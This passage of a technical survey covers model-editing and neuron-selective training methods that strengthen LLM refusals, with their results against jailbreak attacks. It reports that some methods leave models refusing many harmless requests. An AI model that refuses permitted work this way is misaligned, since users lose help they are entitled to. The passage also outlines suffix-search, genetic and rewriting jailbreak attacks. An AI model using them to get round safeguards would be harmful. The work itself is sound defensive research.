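To get v*, ROME freezes the weights and puts a trial vector in place of the block's output at that token. Gradient descent adjusts the vector until the model predicts the new answer. A second term in the loss penalizes changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the edit changes the landmark's location to Paris but not what kind of thing the model takes it to be. The formula then writes the key-value pair into the matrix.

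Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their set of 21,919 false statements. Each comes with rephrased prompts and with prompts about similar subjects whose answers should stay the same. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one for 100.0 percent of edits and 96.4 percent of rephrasings. For similar subjects, the correct answer was more probable than the new one 75.4 percent of the time, down from 78.1 percent before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer scored 100.0, 87.9 and 40.4 percent on the same three measures. This scoring is lenient because it only compares the probabilities of two answers, and the model may write something else.

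An edit also changes a fact in only one direction. Teaching the model that the Space Needle is Seattle's iconic landmark doesn't teach it that Seattle's iconic landmark is the Space Needle, so changing both takes two edits.

### MEMIT: many edits over several layers

ROME inserts one pair at a time and insists on an exact match. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced a few months later, inserts a whole batch and accepts small errors on the new pairs. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the major difference between the two objectives. If the columns of K₁ are the new keys, the columns of V₁ are the new values and R = V₁ − WK₁ is the matrix of gaps, the change to W is:

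Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is C multiplied by a constant that sets how much weight the old pairs get relative to the new ones. In the example above, with C₀ = diag(4, 1), the edited output for (1, 1) is (0.44, 1.56), which is 56 percent of the way to the target. In return, the output for the common key moves by only 0.16 and the output for the rare key by 0.63.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J), because smaller changes to each matrix tend to be more robust. It first finds an activation at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. It then updates layer 3, aimed at closing one sixth of the gap between the current layer 8 activation and this target. The update to layer 4 is aimed at one fifth of the remaining gap, and so on up to layer 8, where the update is aimed at all of it. MEMIT recalculates the activations after each update, because changing one layer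 alters the keys in the next.

After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9 percent on the edited prompts, 88.6 on rephrasings and 73.7 on similar subjects, compared with 83.5 on similar subjects for the unedited model. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored 50.2, 50.4 and 50.2, about the same as choosing randomly between the old and new answers. For small numbers of edits, ROME generalized better to rephrasings, which Meng and colleagues attributed to its exact constraint.

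### AlphaEdit: staying out of the directions in use

MEMIT still trades old knowledge against new. AlphaEdit, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tries to remove that trade by allowing changes only in directions that the preserved knowledge doesn't use. The columns of K₀ are keys for 100,000 facts drawn from Wikipedia. The eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ are directions in key space, and each eigenvalue measures how heavily those facts use its direction. AlphaEdit keeps the eigenvectors with eigenvalues near zero as the columns of a matrix Û and builds a projection from them:

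P = Û Ûᵀ

Multiplying any change by P strips out the part that would act on preserved keys. If the eigenvectors kept in Û have eigenvalues of exactly zero, then:

(W + ΔP) K₀ = W K₀

This leaves the old outputs as they were, however large the change is. The update the method applies is:

ΔP = R K₁ᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, so new edits also disturb those edits less. The identity matrix I comes from a penalty on large changes.

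In the two-dimensional example, C = diag(4, 1), so old keys use both directions and neither is free. If C were diag(4, 0), P would keep only the second coordinate. Without the penalty, the edited matrix would then be [[1, −1], [0, 2]], which meets the target and leaves the output for the common key (1, 0) unchanged. ROME's formula gives nearly the same matrix when the second entry of C is tiny. The two methods differ mainly in how they treat directions that old keys use only a little.

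In real models almost no eigenvalue is exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues count every direction below 0.01 as free. The protection is therefore approximate, and it extends only to knowledge that the 100,000 facts represent. They tested the method on Llama 3 (8B) with 2,000 CounterFact edits in sequence:

| Method | Edited prompts (%) | Rephrasings (%) | Similar subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
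| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

AlphaEdit did far better than the other methods, but its score on similar subjects still fell by more than 21 points. The size of its lead depends on the model. On GPT-J, MEMIT reached 98.6 percent on the edited prompts, and AlphaEdit's advantage was mostly on similar subjects.

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reran the Llama 3 test with the original code and got 99.3, 93.4 and 69.0 percent. Performance held up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000, and the method's advantage did not carry over consistently to newer models. Long series of edits also weakened refusals. This may be partly because the preserved facts come from Wikipedia, which gives the projection little information about which directions refusals use.

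### Whether tracing picks the right layer

ROME and MEMIT edit layers selected using causal tracing. Meng and colleagues supported this choice by running ROME at every combination of layer and token. On average, edits worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, where tracing effects were also strongest. But this agreement between averages doesn't show that tracing a particular fact helps predict where to edit it.

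Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, measured the tracing effect of each one at several layers, and ran ROME at the same layers. Their score for an edit is the share of the possible gain in probability that it achieved:

rewrite score = (P(new answer) after − P(new answer) before) / (1 − P(new answer) before)

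The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, so edits did slightly worse on facts that tracing located there. The correlation was close to zero at most other layers. Layer choice alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in the score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

ROME succeeded so often that tracing had little variation to predict. Its average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent everywhere except the last layer, where failures probably account for much of the 94.7 percent of variance explained by layer choice. Tracing also added little when Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with MEMIT, with two versions of fine-tuning that limited how far each weight could move, and with other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Across all of these, the choice of layer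 explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 points. It helped most when the edit had to make the model state a true fact despite noise on the subject, which is the same condition that tracing creates.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Each layer adds to a running total, so a strong enough change at layer 6 might outweigh a fact that the model normally retrieves at layers 16 to 20. In that case, many layers could store a given fact, and training happens to have put it in some of them. But they acknowledge that rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages it, so where information enters should matter.

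Hase and colleagues also argue that tracing finds where the model carries information during a computation, which is not necessarily where an edit would work best. This seems the safer conclusion. Tracing still has some value, since it pointed to the feed-forward blocks and the subject's last token, and both turned out to be good places to edit on average. Their tests covered only short English prompts about facts, on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

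### Evidence that the mechanism matters

The best counter-evidence comes from Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, but argue that a better account of the mechanism helps. In their account, a model recalls a fact in two stages. Some feed-forward layers look up the subject's attributes and add them to its activations, then other components extract the relevant attribute and turn it into an answer. Methods that score components by their effect on the output tend to favor the extraction stage. Editing there can change the answer but leave the old fact in the activations, where other components can still read it.

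They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, partly with facts about which sport an athlete plays. They found the lookup layers for these facts by training probes to predict the sport from the activations and taking the layers where probe accuracy rose fastest. They then used ordinary gradient training on only the chosen components to change the sport the model gives for 16 or 64 athletes. The lookup, tracing and random selections all had the same number of parameters.

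The edited models then answered multiple-choice questions, a format not used in the edits. Only the lookup edits carried over substantially, beating edits at the other locations by more than 40 percent in how often the model chose the new sport. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63 percent of the overwritten facts came back when tracing had chosen the components to edit, compared with about 20 percent when the lookup analysis had. After the tracing-based edits, probes could still identify the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers.

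The retraining result comes from one task. On CounterFact, retraining recovered almost nothing, whichever components the edit changed. When the edit changed the sport of every player of a given sport to golf, retraining on half of those players easily restored the original sport for the rest. The lookup analysis also takes manual work and used different techniques for the two datasets.

These results fit with those of Hase and colleagues better than the opposing conclusions suggest. A strong edit can produce the new answer from almost any layer, so immediate success is weak evidence that the location was right. The location did matter in harder tests, which changed the format of the question or retrained the model. Those tests are the relevant ones for refusals, which have to survive both disguised requests and later fine-tuning.

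### What changes when the target is a refusal

ROME needs a subject, which gives the key, and a target. In an edit that makes a model place the Space Needle in Paris, the subject is "Space Needle" and the target is "Paris". A harmful request may have no word that serves as the subject, because the harm can lie in how ordinary words combine. An edit to refusals also has no single target string, and it has to cover every request of a certain kind rather than one statement.

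Moral judgments are an intermediate case. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME to them by taking the key from the last token of the phrase that describes the action. It edits an editing library's default layer without running causal tracing. This choice of key works when a short phrase names the action, but a jailbreak prompt often hides the action in a long story.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *EVA*, instead anchor the edit to harmful words. Their reasoning is that a jailbreak can change everything around a concept such as "hack" or "bomb" but still has to refer to it somehow. For a text-only model the method works as follows:

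1. GPT-4o reads each harmful request in the editing set and picks out the word that carries the harm.
2. The method generates several harmful sentences containing that word and averages the key at its position, much as ROME averages over random prefixes.
3. With the weights frozen, it optimizes a value that makes the model answer "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that." A second term keeps the model's predictions on harmless inputs close to the original ones.
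4. It writes all the pairs into the down matrices of several layers with MEMIT's formula, using a C estimated from Wikipedia.

The method takes its layers from earlier work on editing facts, so it never locates refusals. Wang and colleagues checked this choice on two models that also process images, by editing one layer at a time and measuring safety and general ability. The best layers were 8 and 9, the same ones already known for the underlying language models. The results of Hase and colleagues suggest choosing a layer this way, by trying several and comparing the outcomes.

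The main test used four sets of harmful requests, one of which also supplied the editing data, and three kinds of attack. One attack searches for a suffix that breaks the model's refusal, another evolves disguised prompts with a genetic algorithm, and the third uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. The table gives the average attack success rate over all twelve combinations. MT-Bench measures the quality of ordinary conversation.

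| Model | ASR, unedited (%) | ASR, edited (%) | ASR, edited, new attacks (%) | MT-Bench, unedited | MT-Bench, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 82.1 | 6.8 | 11.2 | 6.77 | 6.84 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 6.89 | 6.31 |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3 | 8.9 | 12.2 | 7.93 | 7.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 7.79 | 7.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.4 | 1.2 | 11.3 | 8.82 | 8.48 |

The "new attacks" column is more informative than the one before it, for which the attackers prepared their prompts against the unedited model. When they prepared new prompts against the edited Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate rose from 1.2 to 11.3 percent. That is still far below 63.4 percent, but the increase means that some of the apparent protection came from testing with outdated attacks.

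On Vicuna, EVA was only slightly safer than Circuit Breakers, a training method that disrupts harmful internal activations. Circuit Breakers had an average attack success rate of 7.3 percent. The two methods differed more in conversation quality, where Circuit Breakers scored 5.25 on MT-Bench. EVA took 0.4 hours on one GPU, compared with 1.0 for Circuit Breakers and 1.5 for LoRA.

EVA avoids the problem of open-ended output by linking every harmful word to the same refusal sentence. When Wang and colleagues instead trained the edit to explain what was wrong with each request, the suffix attack succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B 21.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.8 percent for the fixed sentence. They think that varied targets pull the edit in different directions and that such a small change can't encode many different replies. A developer who wants a model to explain each refusal would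 probably need another method.

The choice of words used as keys also matters. When Llama-2-7B-Chat picked them, only 54.5 percent of its choices matched GPT-4o's. With Llama's choices, the edited Llama 2 still resisted almost all suffix attacks, but its score on MT-Bench, which tests ordinary conversation, fell from 6.31 to 5.39.

Editing with requests from one category of harm, such as cybercrime, also reduced attack success in other categories. Wang and colleagues attribute this to harmful words from different categories and datasets having similar keys at the edited layer. That similarity would also help with requests that avoid the exact words in the editing set.

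The same similarity could be a problem for harmless requests. A history question about a bomb contains the same word as a request to build one, and its key at that token may be close to the edited one. The second term in step 3 is meant to limit such effects, but MT-Bench and the seven standard language tasks in the evaluation probably contain few questions that would test this. The image experiments give some idea of the risk. For the image-reading version of Qwen2.5, EVA also edits the key of one piece of the image, normally the piece that the harmful word attends to most. When a randomly chosen piece was used instead, attacks on one safety benchmark still failed every time, but the model's score on a test of general ability fell from 56.9 to 10.4.

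## Training only the selected neurons to strengthen refusals

EVA calculates its weight change from a formula and ties every harmful word to one refusal sentence. Most other localized refusal edits use ordinary training. The developer scores the neurons or weights with a search like those described earlier, freezes everything outside the selected set, and trains the rest on harmful prompts paired with refusals. The refusals can differ from prompt to prompt, because the loss only measures how improbable the model finds each one:

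loss = −average over examples of Σ log P(next refusal token | prompt, earlier refusal tokens)

Published versions of this recipe differ in how many weights they train, how long they train them, and whether the training data include harmless prompts with helpful answers. The last difference matters for interpreting the results.

### From one matrix to scattered neurons

*Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced DINM, an early version of this approach that needs only one example. DINM runs the model on a harmful prompt, once with a safe answer and once with an unsafe one, and picks the layer where the activations differ most. It then trains the whole down matrix of that layer's feed-forward block for a few steps. One term in the loss raises the probability of the safe answer, and another penalizes changes in the model's predictions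 on an unrelated question.

In Llama-2-7B, a single down matrix holds 45 million weights, only about 0.7 percent of the model, but it includes every neuron in the block, whatever its function. Choosing the layer by raw distance between activations is also imprecise. Activations tend to grow larger from layer to layer, so this measure may favor late layers whether or not refusals depend on them. *NeuronTune* (2025) attributes needless refusals and lost ability to coarse interventions on whole layers, and proposes working with individual neurons instead.

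SN-Tune, the method of Zhao and colleagues, trains neurons scattered across the whole network that make up about 0.5 percent of its parameters. Training takes one pass over 50 documents in which a model refuses a harmful request.

They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct with plain harmful requests and with three automated jailbreak attacks. Before training, the model answered 30 percent of the plain requests, and the attacks succeeded 74 to 82 percent of the time. After training, the model answered none of the plain requests, one attack never succeeded, and the other two succeeded 4 percent of the time. The average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 65.5 to 2.0 percent. Circuit Breakers, a method that disrupts the model's activations, reached 3.0 percent but took 24 minutes to train, compared with 2 minutes for EVA.

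SN-Tune also worked on base models, which have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions or refuse. The average attack success rate fell from 98.8 to 5.3 percent for Llama-2-7B and from 100 to 13.5 percent for Llama-3-8B. Circuit Breakers left both above 90 percent.

These are large effects for such a small change. The learning rate was 0.000001, and training on 50 documents takes at most 50 updates. With Adam, a common optimizer whose steps are about the size of the learning rate, no weight would move by much more than 0.00005, and typical weights in these models are hundreds of times larger than that.

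On the Llama-2-7B base model, one pass through SN-Tune's training data raised the average score on three general tests slightly, from 29.8 to 31.6, but ten passes reduced both that score and the attack success rate (ASR) to zero. A model that refuses everything, including mathematics problems, would produce this result, and the training data contain no harmless requests to discourage the model from refusing them.

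Three passes at a tenth of the usual learning rate cut the general score to 6.8. This is hard to explain, because they should move the weights less than one pass at the full rate. Something other than the total amount of training may have affected the score.

### Sharing one update among similar neurons

NeST, the method of Behrouzi and colleagues, trains far fewer parameters because similar neurons share an update. Each neuron in NeST corresponds to one column of the gate or up matrix. After the probe selects the neurons, NeST records each one's highest activation on every prompt in the probing set. It then uses k-means clustering to group neurons with similar activations, separately for each matrix.

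NeST chooses the number of clusters with the silhouette score. If a is a neuron's average distance to the others in its own cluster, and b is its average distance to the neurons in the nearest other cluster, its silhouette is:

(b − a) / max(a, b)

A neuron with a = 1 and b = 4 scores 0.75, so it fits its own cluster much better than any other. NeST uses the grouping with the highest average score. If no grouping scores well enough, it puts all selected neurons of the matrix in one cluster.

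Each cluster c then gets one trainable list of numbers, u, which NeST adds to the weights w of every neuron i in the cluster:

w′ᵢ = wᵢ + u_c

Suppose two neurons in a cluster have the weights (0.5, −0.2) and (0.1, 0.3), and training produces the shared update u = (0.05, −0.1). Adding u to both gives (0.55, −0.3) and (0.15, 0.2), so the neurons change by the same amount but still have different weights.

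In Llama-3.2-1B, a gate matrix has 2,048 rows and 8,192 columns, and full fine-tuning trains all 16.8 million entries. With four clusters, NeST trains four lists of 2,048 numbers, or 8,192 in total, however many neurons the clusters contain.

This scheme is closely related to LoRA. Put the lists u side by side as the columns of a matrix U, and let Z be a table of ones and zeros that records which neuron belongs to which cluster. The edited matrix is:

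W′ = W + UZ

LoRA replaces W with W + γAB and trains both A and B. NeST in effect trains only A, because the probe and the clustering fix B in advance. Its update therefore has rank at most the number of clusters, but unlike LoRA's, it changes only the selected neurons' columns.

Sharing u makes sense only if the neurons in a cluster would move in similar directions anyway. The gradient for u is the sum of the gradients of the neurons that share it, so opposing gradients cancel. In Llama-3.2-1B, Behrouzi and colleagues found that gradients were consistently more similar between neurons in the same cluster than between neurons in different clusters.

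Still, sharing updates between neurons makes the models somewhat less safe. Averaged over ten models, the attack success rate was 1.5 percent with one cluster per matrix (0.3 million trained parameters) and 1.1 percent with the default clustering (0.4 million). It fell to 0.3 percent when every selected neuron had its own update, which took 5.3 million trained parameters. That is still under 0.1 percent of the average model's parameters, so a developer who cares most about safety might reasonably skip the clustering.

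### NeST compared with other methods

Behrouzi and colleagues compared NeST, LoRA and full fine-tuning on ten text models with about 1 to 15 billion parameters. Each method used five passes over the same 20,000 training examples. The main test used 1,000 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak. Qwen3Guard, a separate model, judged the answers, and another model, Llama Guard, judged them again.

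| Method | Numbers trained (millions) | ASR, WildJailbreak (%) | Same test, Llama Guard as judge (%) | ASR, JailBreakV (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 44.5 | 17.0 | 38.7 |
| full fine-tuning | 7,616.5 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| LoRA | 4.1 | 7.6 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Circuit Breakers | 29.3 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 28.1 |
| SN-Tune | 115.8 | 50.4 | 11.2 | 33.2 |
| NeST | 0.4 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 1.5 |

NeST nearly matched full fine-tuning on the main test while training a tiny fraction of the parameters. It also worked on four models that accept images, cutting their average ASR from 55.3 to 1.1 percent. These tests used fixed prompts, so the attacker couldn't adapt to the edited model. In one adaptive test, a program mutated jailbreak prompts over 20,000 queries to Phi-4. Its success rate fell from 0.78 to 0.03 percent, but the attack had barely worked on the unedited model, so this result is weak evidence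 of how NeST would hold up against a strong attack.

NeST's lead over LoRA is less secure than the main test suggests. When Llama Guard replaces Qwen3Guard as the judge, the gap shrinks from 6.5 points to half a point, all of it due to Llama-3.2-1B. On that model, Llama Guard flagged 12.6 percent of answers with LoRA and 3.3 percent with NeST. Over the other nine models, the averages were 3.4 percent with LoRA and 3.9 percent with NeST. Llama Guard flagged fewer answers than Qwen3Guard from the unedited models but more from the NeST models, so leniency alone doesn't explain the judges' disagreement.

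The LoRA baseline was also weak, because Behrouzi and colleagues gave it a rank of 1, the smallest possible, to keep its size close to NeST's. The sizes they list don't quite fit this description. For Llama-3.2-1B they list 3.3 million parameters, but rank-1 additions to all three feed-forward matrices come to about 0.5 million.

Even at rank 1, LoRA should have had enough capacity. It can represent any update that NeST can make with one cluster per matrix, and that version of NeST reached an ASR of 1.5 percent. LoRA's ASR of 7.6 percent is therefore probably due to how it was trained. It used the same optimization settings as full fine-tuning, although LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate. Most of its failures came from three models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Phi-4, and its ASR averaged 3.7 percent on the other seven.

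With SN-Tune, the ASR was higher after refusal training than before it on seven of the ten models, which suggests that the training damaged the models or did not run as intended. The paper lists the data and training length for the other trained methods but not for SN-Tune. On Phi-4-mini, the re-test trained 598.6 million parameters, or 16 percent of the model, while Zhao and colleagues select well under 1 percent.

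The two judges also disagreed about SN-Tune. On Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen3Guard classified 35.9 percent of the answers as unsafe, and Llama Guard 0.1 percent. This would fit a damaged model whose answers were neither clear refusals nor real help. If SN-Tune also had five passes through the data, serious damage would be likely, judging by its own experiments.

### Training 1 percent of the weights for 100 steps

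Qi and colleagues also tested SN-Tune, and it did considerably better. Their own method, Safety Enhancement Tuning (SET), selects individual weights instead of whole neurons. It trains the 1 percent of weights with the highest Expected Safety Impact for 100 steps on 800 examples. They compared it on base models with SN-Tune and a random selection, both also limited to 1 percent of the weights. The table shows the ASR on HarmBench after training on harmful prompts with plain refusals.

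| Weights trained | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-14B (%) | Llama-3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 72.4 | 55.1 | 41.2 |
| random 1 percent | 61.2 | 46.2 | 32.7 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 31.8 | 23.4 | 18.4 |
| SN-Tune, 1 percent | 29.7 | 21.8 | 17.0 |
| SET, 1 percent | 7.2 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| all | 6.0 | 2.9 | 4.0 |

SN-Tune clearly worked here, slightly better than LoRA and much better than random weights. Together with the original results, this suggests that SN-Tune works but depends heavily on its settings, and that the 50.4 percent from the NeST comparison shouldn't count as its normal performance. It still fell well short of the near-perfect refusals that Zhao and colleagues reported. However, they scored answers by searching for keywords, while Qi and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

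SET also came close to full fine-tuning with a second dataset, whose refusals include reasoning about why the request is harmful. On disguised prompts from WildJailbreak, training on that dataset lowered Llama-3-8B's ASR from 62.5 to 19.1 percent with SET and to 17.6 percent with full fine-tuning.

These figures warrant caution. The judge rated each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning full compliance, counted as a successful attack, so an answer with explicitly prohibited content could receive a 4 and count as safe. The gap between SET and full fine-tuning in the table is also exactly 1.2 points for all three models, which is unusually regular because chance alone should make the results vary by about a point.

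Qi and colleagues didn't test for needless refusals, although their training data contained only harmful prompts. They tested the abilities of instruction-tuned versions of two of the models and found little loss in mathematics, general knowledge and coding. That makes blanket refusal unlikely, but it doesn't show how SET handles harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### Training random neurons instead

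If the choice of neurons matters, training an equal number of random ones should give a worse result. Switching the selected neurons off shows whether a model's existing refusals depend on them, but not whether training them is a good way to produce better refusals, which is what a developer wants to know.

SET's comparison with random weights seems to favor selection strongly, but it was a short race. With Adam, one step lowers the loss by approximately:

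learning rate × sum of the absolute gradients of the trainable weights

If the selected weights have gradients ten times the average, then at the start of training, one step on them achieves as much as ten steps on the same number of random weights. Expected Safety Impact favors weights whose gradients have a large effect on safety, so it should do well when training stops after 100 steps. Random weights might catch up with longer training. Training a random 5 percent of the weights also lowered the ASR of both tested models more than training a random 1 percent did, but the ASR stayed above 20 percent, compared with about 6 percent for SET.

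*ACTR* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained random neurons for longer and also measured needless refusals. It studied two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-12B, which write out their reasoning before they answer. In languages other than English, such a model may write in its reasoning that a request is harmful and then answer it anyway. ACTR is meant to make the answer agree with the reasoning.

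Here, a neuron is a row or column of an attention matrix. The search ranks neurons by how much the answer's activations change when each is removed, once with reasoning turned on and once with it off. It selects the neurons that rank in the top 3 percent only with reasoning on.

ACTR doesn't train on written refusals. For each of 4,200 jailbreak prompts in six languages, the model generates eight attempts. GPT-4o-mini labels the reasoning and the answer of each attempt separately as safe or unsafe. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if the labels match and 0 if they don't, and training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely:

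advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If six of the eight attempts match, each match gets an advantage of 0.58 and each mismatch gets −1.73. If all eight match, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Unsafe reasoning followed by an unsafe answer also earns the full reward, so the method relies on the model's reasoning usually being safe already.

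Zhang and colleagues repeated this training with the same number of randomly chosen neurons, keeping the settings the same. AdvBench-X and MultiJail are sets of harmful requests in several languages. The harmless XSTest prompts again measure needless refusals.

| Model | Neurons trained | ASR, AdvBench-X (%) | ASR, MultiJail (%) | Refused, harmful XSTest (%) | Refused, harmless XSTest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
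| Qwen3-8B | none | 10.27 | 15.46 | 77.0 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | random | 1.34 | 1.90 | 86.0 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | selected | 0.42 | 1.63 | 89.5 | 6.4 |
| Gemma4-12B | none | 2.31 | 7.89 | 82.0 | 4.8 |
| Gemma4-12B | random | 1.13 | 1.86 | 83.0 | 46.8 |
| Gemma4-12B | selected | 0.93 | 1.72 | 89.0 | 4.8 |

Training the selected neurons instead of random ones improved ASR by less than one percentage point in every case, but the two methods differed more on harmless prompts. After training random neurons, Qwen3-8B refused about half of the harmless prompts, and Gemma4-12B's refusal rate rose by 42 percentage points on harmless requests and only 1 point on harmful ones. The models had become more likely to refuse in general, without getting much better at recognizing harm. After training the selected neurons, both models refused more harmful requests and almost no additional harmless ones.

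Training random neurons lowered the attack success rate (ASR) almost as far as training the selected ones, so a low ASR after training is poor evidence that a search found the right neurons. The selected neurons did matter for the original refusals. Switching them off in Gemma4-12B raised the ASR on AdvBench-X from 2.3 to 40.5 percent, while switching off random ones raised it only to 3.4 percent. A model can evidently learn to refuse through neurons that contributed little to its original refusals.

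The comparison has some weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues report only one figure per model for random training, so it isn't clear how much the result depends on which random neurons they drew. When they switched neurons off, the random set had the same distribution across layers as the selected set, but for training they mention matching only the number of neurons. All training prompts were jailbreaks, so neither version was trained to keep answering harmless requests.

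*SafeEvo* also compared its refusal mask with a random mask, and training the selected neurons lowered the ASR much further than training random ones. Selection therefore helped in all three studies, making refusals much stronger in two and much more precise in the third. Training length may explain part of this difference. ACTR's three passes through its prompts amount to nearly 800 updates or more, compared with SET's 100, so its random neurons had more time to match the selected neurons' ASR. The studies also differ in their training objectives and in the units they train. The surge in needless refusals may therefore not be typical of random neurons, which caused hardly any in *SafeEvo*.

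The NeST experiments include no such control. They do show that stricter selection isn't always better. Lowering the probe's cutoff from 3 to 2 standard deviations, which admits neurons with weaker scores, cut average ASR from 1.1 to 0.5 percent, while raising the cutoff to 4 increased ASR to 3.7 percent. Since a lower cutoff also means training more neurons, these results don't show whether ASR fell because the added neurons were well chosen or just because more neurons were trained.

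A researcher could run the missing test simply by replacing Z in NeST's formula, W + UZ, with a table that assigns the same number of random neurons to clusters of the same sizes, and keeping the 20,000 training examples. Half of those examples are harmless, so random neurons might not cause the needless refusals seen with ACTR. If random neurons did as well as the selected ones, NeST's low ASR would come from its small, constrained update and its balanced data, and the search for safety neurons would add little.

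## Turning behavioral directions into permanent weight changes

In neuron-selective training, gradient descent on example refusals determines how the selected weights change. A developer can instead measure a direction that separates refusing from complying and use it to edit the weights. The direction can be a pattern in one model's activations or the difference between two models' weights.

### Directions in activations

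To find a refusal direction, a researcher averages the activations at one layer over harmful prompts that the model refuses, then over harmless prompts that it answers:

d = mean activation (harmful, refused) − mean activation (harmless, answered)

If the means are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then d is (2, 0), so only the first coordinate separates the two groups. Activation steering adds a multiple of d while the model runs, with α as the strength:

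h′ = h + αd

Measuring d takes little data. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed it separately from 100 random samples, each with 32 prompts of each kind. On average, the results had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the direction from the full data (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). But the two groups of prompts differ in harmfulness as well as in whether the model refuses. Comparing harmless prompts that the model refused with harmless prompts that it answered gave a direction with a similarity of only about 0.10 to the usual one. The usual "refusal direction" therefore seems to reflect mostly how harmful the prompt is. Adding it to every activation may make harmless prompts look harmful to the model, which could be one reason steering causes needless refusals.

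Building the change into the weights avoids the extra code that steering needs on every call. *MidSteer* (2026) recommends this when a developer will use the change repeatedly, for example as a safety policy for a whole model. But nobody can then reduce its strength for a single request.

### From steering to a weight change

Let W be the last matrix of an attention or feed-forward block and x its input, and scale d to length 1. Amplifying whatever the block already writes along d is a linear operation, so it can be merged with W:

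Wx + α d(dᵀWx) = (W + α d dᵀW) x

The matrix in brackets replaces W. With α = 1, an output of 0.5 along d becomes 1.0, but an output of zero stays zero. As *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) points out, amplification can't induce a feature that isn't already present.

A constant push such as αd doesn't depend on x, so it can be stored in a layer's bias but not in its weight matrix. The bias is a fixed list of numbers that the layer adds after the multiplication. *WAQS* (2026) builds its steering into both the weights and the bias. Llama models have no biases in these layers, so a developer would have to change the architecture slightly to add them.

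*Turning the Spell Around* (2025) approximates a constant push without a bias:

W′ = W + α d w̄ᵀ

Here w̄ is the average of the rows of W. The push on an input x has size α(w̄ · x), which is α times the average entry of the block's original output. That average varies from token to token, and when it is negative, the edit pushes away from refusal. The paper nevertheless reports that aligned models refused harmful prompts more often after the edit and still complied with most harmless ones.

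A direction can also restore refusals that later training has damaged. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) took a refusal direction from Llama-2-7B-Chat and built it into one layer of a version of that model fine-tuned on medical data. The success rate of an attack that searches for harmful suffixes fell from 31 to 4 percent, although another measure of attack success rose from 1.4 to 2.8 percent.

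Even a good weight edit may not reproduce the effect of steering. Editing a block changes only what that block adds to the running total h, while steering after the layer changes h itself. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) report in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* that feed-forward outputs made up only 40 to 70 percent of the size of a layer's output in a small Llama model. They also show that weight updates and steering can express different functions, and that training both together can work better than training either alone.

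### Steer2Edit: a separate strength for each component

The amplification formula uses one strength for the whole matrix, although some parts of it may have nothing to do with refusals. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, calculate a separate strength for each attention head and each neuron, here meaning a hidden unit of a feed-forward block. For a head, W is the matrix that writes its output. For a neuron, it is the column of outgoing weights in the down matrix. The method has four steps:

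1. It measures a direction d for every attention and feed-forward block, by subtracting the average output during helpful answers to harmless requests from the average output during refusals of harmful ones.
2. It scores each component by how well its average output lines up with d. If μ is the component's average input, the score is g = cos(d, Wμ).
3. It turns the score into a strength λ, which is zero for components with weak scores.
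4. It adds a rank-one matrix, the product of one column and one row, to each component that has a nonzero strength.

The formulas for the last two steps are:

λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρβ, 0) / (ρ(1 − β))

W′ = W + λ d kᵀ, where k = Wᵀd / ‖Wᵀd‖

The setting ρ limits the total size of the edit, and β controls how many components stay unchanged. With ρ = 0.2 and β = 0.8, the cutoff is 0.16. A component with a score of 0.20 gets a strength of 1, one with a score of −0.18 gets −0.5, and one with a score of 0.10 stays unchanged.

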